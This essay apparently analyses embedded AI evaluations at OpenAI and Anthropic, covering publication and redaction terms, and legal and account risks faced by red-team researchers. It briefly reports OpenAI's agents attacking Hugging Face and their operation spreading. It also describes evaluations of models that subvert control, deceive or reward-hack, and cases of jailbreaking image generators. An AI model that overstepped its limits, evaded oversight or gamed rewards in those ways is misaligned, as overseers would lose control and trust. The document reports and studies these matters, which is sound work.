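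Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will look for signs of this in training, in evaluations and in OpenAI's own use of its models, and will examine whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. Apollo Research plans to publish two public reports.

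METR's first task at OpenAI is to examine misaligned behavior, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results. METR will set its own priorities within that run and has preliminarily agreed to a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI reportedly considered buying is an unusual choice for an outside check.

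Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the most informative account of its terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating at the task. Transluce can read raw chains of thought, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and internal safety documents. It will work with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs.

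OpenAI must approve each staff member Transluce sends, and may screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly.

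Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI may see the report before publication and request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish anything about internal-only models. OpenAI's 2025 contracts included the same restriction, which fits poorly with this program's purpose of assessing models during training and internal use. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked on released models but failed on the internal one, the public would learn only the first result, while the committee would learn both because it receives the complete, unredacted findings.

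Apollo Research, by contrast, says in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI's concern is reasonable, since a casual remark can be wrong or out of date. But the rule also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation when an engineer has said something awkward. Apollo Research can still disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

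The table compares the two companies' terms.

| Term | Anthropic, with METR | OpenAI, with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams | A set subject for each assessor; OpenAI decides on further requests from Transluce |
| Duration | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Six weeks for Transluce; four months for Apollo Research |
| Veto | None | No general veto, but Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
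| Redaction | Within preset categories, which Anthropic applies | Confidential information, including evidence; for Apollo Research, not merely because a finding is unfavorable |
| Delay | EconoTimes mentions none | OpenAI may request one |
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four and approves Transluce's individual staff |

Both companies let evaluators explain how the restrictions affected their work. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused, using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions. Under OpenAI's 2025 excerpts, by contrast, even the terms of an evaluator's agreement were confidential. Letting evaluators discuss restrictions does little harm to a company with nothing to hide, and it makes excessive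 redaction embarrassing.

### What METR could tell the public about Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the value of such rights. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because a company whose models improve themselves faster and faster might lose control of the process.

METR's investigation of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis.

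METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain.

Readers can inspect part of the argument. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single measure. Since October 2025, scores on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of doing the analysis gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, and it published that figure too, so skeptical readers can take it into account. METR suggested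 that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are.

Reaching this result required testing unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone would suggest a single jump in ability and otherwise no change of pace. Scores from models that Anthropic had kept internal made that interpretation untenable.

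Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes, so readers must take METR's word for this finding.

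METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about them. This makes the redactions more of a problem, because they keep the data from other scientists who might have interpreted it differently.

Still, METR could do several things that OpenAI's 2025 contracts would not have guaranteed. It freely published its overall conclusions about risk, disclosed that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report also appeared a week after the investigation ended, so Anthropic did not delay it with a long review.

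The case is an imperfect test of the October terms because METR had started two months before Anthropic announced them. METR also describes a right to redact "any non-public information", which sounds broader than a list of preset categories. Even so, the narrower categories might have allowed little or none of the missing evidence to be published, since training data and measures of research speed are commercially sensitive on almost any definition.

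The value of access is clearer in a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which compared what Anthropic had told the public in August with the private version. METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which differed in tone about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it considered more likely too high than too low, and added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private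 figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

Anthropic gave METR access, and METR publicly reported that the company was less certain in private than in its public report. An outsider with only the public report could not have known this. The disclosure also partly answers Gyges, since an evaluator that wanted mainly to please Anthropic would be unlikely to have published it.

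In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) went further, concluding from METR's public findings that Anthropic had apparently crossed its safety policy's threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. The company meets that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

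Shortly before, Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Nobody has shown that METR's report prompted the change. But even with most of the best evidence removed, the public evidence was enough for someone outside the project to hold the company to its own definition.

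### The case for secrecy and the case against it

Anthropic's general reason for confidentiality is that some facts about its safety work would help malicious people, while others are commercially sensitive, such as its computing power use and training methods. It presents embedded evaluators as the solution because they can see information the public cannot and report reasoned conclusions about it.

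Anthropic's stated reason for redacting METR's report has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one. If rivals learned which methods had doubled Anthropic's pace, they might copy them and speed up the race that worries METR. But this argument always coincides with Anthropic's commercial interest, and Anthropic decides which passages to remove. A reader cannot tell whether a missing passage would have helped competitors build dangerous models or only helped them sell better ones.

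Cotra (2026), writing in her own name, argued the opposite in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thought it was too early to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She therefore argued that evaluators should work like scientists and publish as much of the evidence behind their judgments as they can.

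Part of her argument is that companies learn from each other's published reports. Engineers at one laboratory read their competitors' reports for practical ideas about monitoring and training, since law and custom make it hard to share such details privately. Published evidence also lets scientists with no stake in rapid progress join the discussion, and it exposes weak evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell a careful investigation from a friendly one, and a company could pick whichever evaluator was easiest to satisfy.

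Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Her position is often compatible with Anthropic's, because details of how a company monitors its models for bad behavior seldom reveal how to build a stronger model. The two positions conflict most over evidence like the bottleneck analysis, which bears directly on risk but would also interest competitors.

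For that kind of evidence, a company could share the full text privately. OpenAI gives Transluce's unredacted findings to its board committee, though the committee belongs to the foundation attached to the company. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's complete report, by subpoena if necessary. A government body could judge whether a redaction protected the public or the company if it had staff who understood the material and could keep it secret.

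### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

OpenAI's critics object to how little its assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees properly. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must bring OpenAI into the conversation before discussing anything of substance.

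Von Arx thinks such conversations matter because employees know what an outsider has failed to ask. "They help you find your blind spots", she said. An evaluator can request a document only if she knows it exists, and an engineer worried about a training run is more likely to mention it casually than to ask OpenAI's permission first.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and they can use a process to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

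Both descriptions can be true, since a team may get deep access to one training run and none to the conversations around it. But Altman had promised access like an employee's, and Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to that. Mowshowitz welcomed the program and considered the four organizations credible, but concluded that the program did not meet Altman's commitment. He noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the September 12 pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

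OpenAI may yet keep the promise. It and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. The pilot is sensible if OpenAI treats it as a first step.

More access would not settle every doubt. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) considers how to make the results of these visits useful. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, described some of the practical difficulties at a conference on October 15, according to EconoTimes. Evaluators need expertise suited to the system they are testing. When they use inconsistent methods, nobody can compare their results. Repeating a test may require the model's weights.

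Solaiman's other example is the harness, the software that gives an agent's model tools and manages its work. A weaker model with a better harness can outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who has full access to a model but tests it in a poor harness may report that the model cannot do something it does every day inside the company.

### The White House Accord

Government pressure has given the companies a target date. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), in *What's In A Name?*, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Anthropic summarizes one of these commitments as a pledge to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators".

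*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports deadlines the White House announced on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

An auditor normally checks a company against a standard, but these auditors will start a month before the minimum standards are due. Investigators such as METR and Apollo Research can work without a standard because they choose their own questions. Their results are more like research papers than certificates, and it is unclear whether the White House will accept them as audits.

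A company could apparently meet the December deadline with an agreement like OpenAI's with Transluce or one like Anthropic's with METR, but the public would learn quite different amounts from the two, so the publication terms deserve as much attention as the auditors' names. If Google or Meta hired a respected organization under the terms in the first excerpt from OpenAI's 2025 contracts, the organization's findings could remain secret until the company approved them in writing.

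Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Evaluators' independence will depend largely on whether the proposal gives them rights that a company cannot withdraw. If a government paid them and guaranteed their access by law, they would be closer to the bank examiners Anthropic has compared them to, who continue their work after an unfavorable report.

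## Whether the policies protect researchers in practice

Unlike METR or Apollo Research, the language researcher has no contract with a developer. A safe harbor protects her only if it covers tests like hers and she can tell that it does before she sends her first prompt. The developer also has to honor it when its classifiers and staff police accounts, and she has to be free to publish what she finds.

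Most companies' policies promise protection only for research on security flaws. But companies don't always enforce their bans, and their staff may penalize research that a policy allows. What has happened to people who tested models is therefore better evidence than the policies of whether researchers are protected in practice.

### Accounts that companies closed

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing research in the public interest, with the most suspensions at Midjourney. The paper omits most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't check how many people lost access, what they had typed or whether they got their accounts back. OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection promised the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems.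 The paper doesn't date the suspensions, so some may have come before that promise.

One case involving Midjourney is public because the researcher described it himself. Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games* and *The Matrix Resurrections*. In late 2023 he noticed that a new version of Midjourney's image generator could produce near copies of film scenes, including a well-known still from *Joker*. He posted examples on X. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, Midjourney revoked his access and deleted his history the same day.

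Southen opened a new account and reported more results, and Midjourney banned him again. He created two more accounts to finish the project and lost those too, without a refund. By then he was working with Marcus, and the two published their findings in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine.

In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, Marcus and Southen explain that some of their prompts named a film, while others named no film or character and still produced recognizable figures such as Darth Vader. The word "screencap" alone was enough to produce images that closely resembled film frames. In two weeks they found hundreds of recognizable characters. The indirect prompts mattered most to Midjourney's customers because they showed that someone who never mentioned a film could end up publishing an infringing picture.

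Just before Christmas, Midjourney added a clause to its terms forbidding people to use the service "to try to violate the intellectual property rights of others". The penalties included legal action and a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen thought the clause might discourage or even rule out red teaming. Testers can only learn whether the generator copies films by trying to make it produce a copy, so the clause comes close to describing Southen's method.

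It is less certain that Midjourney meant to silence Southen. Marcus called the first ban retaliation, while the joint article says only that Midjourney "apparently sought to suppress" the findings. The timing supports both accounts. But Southen was deliberately producing images that looked like copies of studios' films, and a moderator who knew nothing of his motives might have banned him for that alone. He also co-wrote the 2024 safe harbor proposal, so its description of his suspensions is not independent confirmation.

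The proposed legal safe harbor might not have covered him either, because it would usually require 90 days of confidentiality and he posted his first results almost at once. The proposed appeals process would have suited him better, since a reviewer could have asked why he was making the images.

The bans did not keep the findings from the public. Other people reproduced the effect within two days of the first report. Marcus and Southen also got similar results from OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3, through Microsoft's Bing, and they mention no ban there. But Longpre and colleagues put the cost of repeated suspensions at hundreds of dollars, and add that blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts. An established film artist could manage this, but it would probably stop a doctoral student, whose university would be unlikely to approve a study that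 depended on evading a ban.

### Enforcement totals and disguised users

The evidence on enforcement since then includes more totals than cases involving named testers. According to Anthropic figures quoted by No AI Lockout, a website about account bans, the company banned 1.45 million accounts in one reporting period, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. Roughly 3% of appeals succeeded, if the overturned bans came from those same appeals.

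These totals don't separate researchers from spammers and fraudsters. If one banned account in 10,000 belonged to a safety researcher, 145 researchers would have lost access. The low success rate could mean that Anthropic's reviewers are mostly confirming correct decisions, or that they are upholding bans on researchers whose work broke a usage policy that makes no exception for research.

Anthropic has good reason not to trust everyone who claims to be a researcher. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users whose work could have led to a vaccine or a weapon. One of them reportedly reached Claude from a region where Anthropic doesn't offer it, using virtual computers in the United States and an automatically generated account. Anthropic blocked the users because they had hidden their location and purpose, though it didn't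 know whether any of them was trying to make a pathogen.

These users wanted Claude's help with biology and were not testing its safeguards, so a safe harbor for model research would not have applied to them. But some honest testers look similar from the company's side. Southen kept opening new accounts after Midjourney banned him, and a student in a country where a model isn't available may borrow a friend's login. A company that treats concealment as a sign of bad intent will also catch people who hide who they are only because it has shut them out.

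### Whether researchers can know the rules beforehand

Midjourney added its new clause after Southen had run his first tests. Other researchers face rules that seem to contradict each other. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that from January 15, 2026, X's terms would forbid "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" intended to override safety controls. Yet xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot offered on X, has a mailbox for reports of jailbreaks. A researcher who finds a jailbreak while using Grok on X can therefore report it, but the terms she accepted forbid her to look for one.

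PiunikaWeb also reported that Reddit had banned a forum for discussing ChatGPT jailbreaks. Visitors saw only a notice that the community had broken Rule 8, which usually concerns interference with normal use of the site. The forum probably served pranksters and attackers as well as researchers, so closing it may have prevented some harm. But independent testers lost a place to compare methods, and they learned little from the notice about what they could discuss elsewhere on Reddit.

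When written rules are unclear, researchers look at what others have done without being penalized. Longpre and colleagues found that many start work only after seeing someone else do something similar, and then keep to the same scope. The language researcher has a precedent in the study of attacks in low-resource languages that Yong and others published in 2023. But a published study doesn't oblige any company to tolerate the next one, and OpenAI's usage policy now bans "unsolicited safety testing".

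Researchers can also face penalties that no company controls. In June 2026, during a dispute with the Trump administration over its models Fable and Mythos, Anthropic brought in a well-known bug hunter to help assess security concerns that Amazon had raised. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said they centered on a jailbreak. Security expert Alex Stamos said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

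The bug hunter had helped the Defense Department create its own bounty program, but the administration was now portraying them as a "radical Democrat". Axios raised the broader question of whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research. Anthropic had asked for this work, but its permission did not protect the bug hunter from the government's criticism.

### OpenAI's hacking charge against The New York Times

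OpenAI made the best-known legal accusation against people who probed a model. The New York Times had sued the company for copyright infringement, citing examples of OpenAI's software reproducing Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI tried to have the case dismissed partly by alleging that the newspaper's research into the model amounted to hacking.

According to Marcus and Southen, some of the newspaper's prompts were just the first few words of an article, which the model then continued. An ordinary reader might do the same with a half-remembered sentence.

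In late January 2024, OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include research on models. By early March, it was in court accusing the New York Times of hacking. The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because the Times was collecting evidence for a lawsuit, which is hard to describe as research meant to improve the safety of the system or its users. Still, an outside researcher reading about the case would learn that OpenAI was willing to describe unwelcome prompting as hacking when its own interests were at stake.

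When Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motions to dismiss on April 4, 2025, he did not reject the Times's examples over how the newspaper had obtained them. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him as relying on numerous examples of allegedly infringing outputs, including more than 100 pages that the Times had attached to its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) explains that these examples, together with "widely publicized" reports of infringement by users, were enough for the contributory infringement claims to proceed. Those claims alleged that OpenAI had materially contributed to its users' copyright infringement.

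The ruling apparently left the hacking charge unresolved. McCarthy (2025), in *A Review of the NYT v. Microsoft AI-Copyright Ruling*, goes through the decision issue by issue, from the statute of limitations to trademark dilution, and describes no finding on hacking. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. So the ruling suggests that a court may consider evidence that a company says was obtained improperly, but it doesn't establish that the prompting was lawful.

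The claims that depended most directly on the examples are no longer in the case. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the news organizations voluntarily dropped their argument that OpenAI had materially contributed to infringement. Stein then refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). That change concerned copyright doctrine, not how the Times had tested the model.

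The contributory infringement claim also posed a legal risk to testers, because it requires someone else to have infringed directly, and here that would be the user who typed the prompt. In comments on McCarthy's review, the law professor Eric Goldman noted that it is still unsettled whether the model, the user or both generate an output. A researcher who gets a model to reproduce an article could therefore help prove a case against the developer and face a claim herself. She might have a good fair use defense, but the developer's safe harbor would not prevent the newspaper from suing her.

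### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Of the three, only Korbak has said that OpenAI told him he was fired for sharing information with METR, and OpenAI has not confirmed this.

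OpenAI first said that the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It also spoke of a pattern of misconduct. On October 9 it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the specific violations. Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

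The three former employees gave different explanations:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.
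- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts come partly from their posts on X and partly from a joint letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on October 8. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They mentioned rumors about a board-level memo and said OpenAI had never raised the matter with them.

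The main factual disagreement is about how clear the rules were. OpenAI says the three violated "clear policies". The letter says the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be partly true, since OpenAI may have had a clear general rule on confidential material but no clear rule on what an employee could tell an auditor the company had invited. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the relevant rule and the date it took effect, without revealing anything about the individuals.

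An employer can have legitimate reasons to keep the details of a dismissal private, and the three are defending their own conduct. Without documents from either side, outsiders cannot tell who is right about Korbak. Wang's claims are about an email account. Even if they are entirely accurate, they are not evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for talking to auditors.

All three were employees, whom research safe harbors do not cover. A company's promise to outside testers doesn't limit its power to discipline its own staff, who must rely on employment and whistleblower law. But outside evaluators depend on employees to explain systems and point out what is missing. If an engineer thinks she could lose her job for answering METR frankly, METR will learn less, whatever its contract allows it to see.

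Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former co-workers had become afraid to speak. They gave no number, and having just left, they were not well placed to measure how widespread the fear was. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors in November. But it gave the assessors less access than Altman had promised, and Apollo Research may talk freely only to employees approved in advance. Nobody has shown that the dismissals led to those restrictions.

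In a September letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited new reports that the company might have restricted the outside audit and understated how far its agents' operation had spread. These allegations were secondhand. METR had still been able to publish a detailed report on the incident in late August.

### What the measurements can show

The best-known evidence that researchers hold back comes from the 2024 safe harbor proposal. Longpre and coauthors collected observations from informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who evaluated AI models, then sorted them into six themes. Their summary does not include the number of participants or how many had abandoned a study, and it does not separate personal experiences from secondhand accounts.

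The discussions are more useful for showing how fear of penalties changes research. If researchers choose milder attacks or avoid testing what a model does with tools because of it, they may publish as many papers as before but study the most serious risks less.

Longpre (2024) said in an October talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, that the fear was greatest among people without connections to leading laboratories. They worried about losing their accounts and the chance of a job at the companies they tested. A company could keep every promise about lawsuits and accounts and still decline to hire someone who had embarrassed it. Longpre also said academics had told him they wanted to post their findings on Twitter before somebody else published, so researchers can be too hasty about publishing as well as too cautious.

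Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 transparency audit in which developers on average met only 25% of the criteria on policy enforcement and evaluation. This suggests that outsiders could learn little about how companies enforced their rules. The audit doesn't measure how often companies enforced them against researchers, and a company could meet some of the same criteria by publishing a clear but very strict policy.

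Scoring companies on the 2023 White House commitments has a similar problem. A company with a generous bounty for security flaws would deserve credit for keeping its promise, even if it closed the language researcher's account the same week. Stanford HAI called the companies' compliance uneven and pointed out that their policies did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to American national security. Several of the people who had proposed the safe harbor made that judgment, which was about written rules.

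A more useful score would measure what happens to individual studies, because researchers need this information and company policy pages provide almost none of it. An independent group could ask each developer for permission to run the same jailbreak study, record how long the answer took, and then run the approved tests from ordinary accounts. These tests would show whether the company's enforcement staff knew about the permission its research staff had given. The group could also record suspensions, time to reinstatement and objections to publication.

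### Few lawsuits and many critical papers

A developer could reasonably reply that researchers are managing well enough. The 2024 proposal lists 20 studies in which outsiders found weaknesses in released models, on subjects from low-resource languages to removing a model's safeguards through further training. Several of the proposal's authors had worked on these studies. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that OpenAI was often lax about enforcing its rules. Damaging findings have kept appearing since. In July 2026, for example, Mindgard demonstrated a Grok jailbreak that produced prohibited images.

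Lawsuits against testers also appear to be rare. Longpre and colleagues had good reason to cite a case in which an AI developer sued someone for good-faith testing, but the AI example they gave was OpenAI's argument against The New York Times. Developers have strong practical reasons not to sue. Suing a graduate student would bring bad publicity, draw attention to the flaw, and probably discourage others from reporting flaws privately.

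This is good evidence that the language researcher is unlikely to be sued. If developers regularly sued academics, at least some cases would be public, since American lawsuits usually leave a record. The argument is weaker for threats, because a researcher who receives a lawyer's letter may drop the study and tell nobody.

The evidence on account suspensions is weaker still. A suspension leaves no public record unless the researcher talks about it, and most of those who spoke to Longpre and colleagues wanted to remain anonymous. Published papers don't fill the gap, because they come from researchers who completed their studies. Suppose 100 students plan to test a chatbot. 30 give up after reading the usage policy, 10 more lose their accounts and abandon the work, and 60 publish. Readers see 60 critical papers and perhaps one complaint about a suspension, so they can't tell that 40 students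 gave up.

The example uses invented numbers, and the real share of abandoned studies could be much smaller. Critics of the companies can't treat the absence of evidence as proof of a large chilling effect. Researchers also abandon studies when they run out of money, lose interest, or find that someone else has published first. A researcher may blame the usage policy for a project that had other problems.

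The models that researchers choose to study offer some indirect evidence of whether the policies protect them. Fear of suspension would explain why so many red teamers chose Meta's Llama, which people can run without an account. But downloadable weights also let researchers look inside a model and keep it unchanged throughout an experiment, so they might have chosen Llama even if no company had ever closed an account.

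Comparing research before and after a policy change would be a better test. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on models in January 2024, and by that November Cohere had removed its permission for adversarial attacks. If such promises affect what researchers do, the number of published attacks on OpenAI's models should have grown faster after January than the number on Google's, and work on Cohere's models should have slowed. The models' popularity also changed over this period, which would make the comparison less clear. Interviews with people who registered a study with a university ethics board but never finished it could help explain any difference, because they had written down their plans before anything deterred them.
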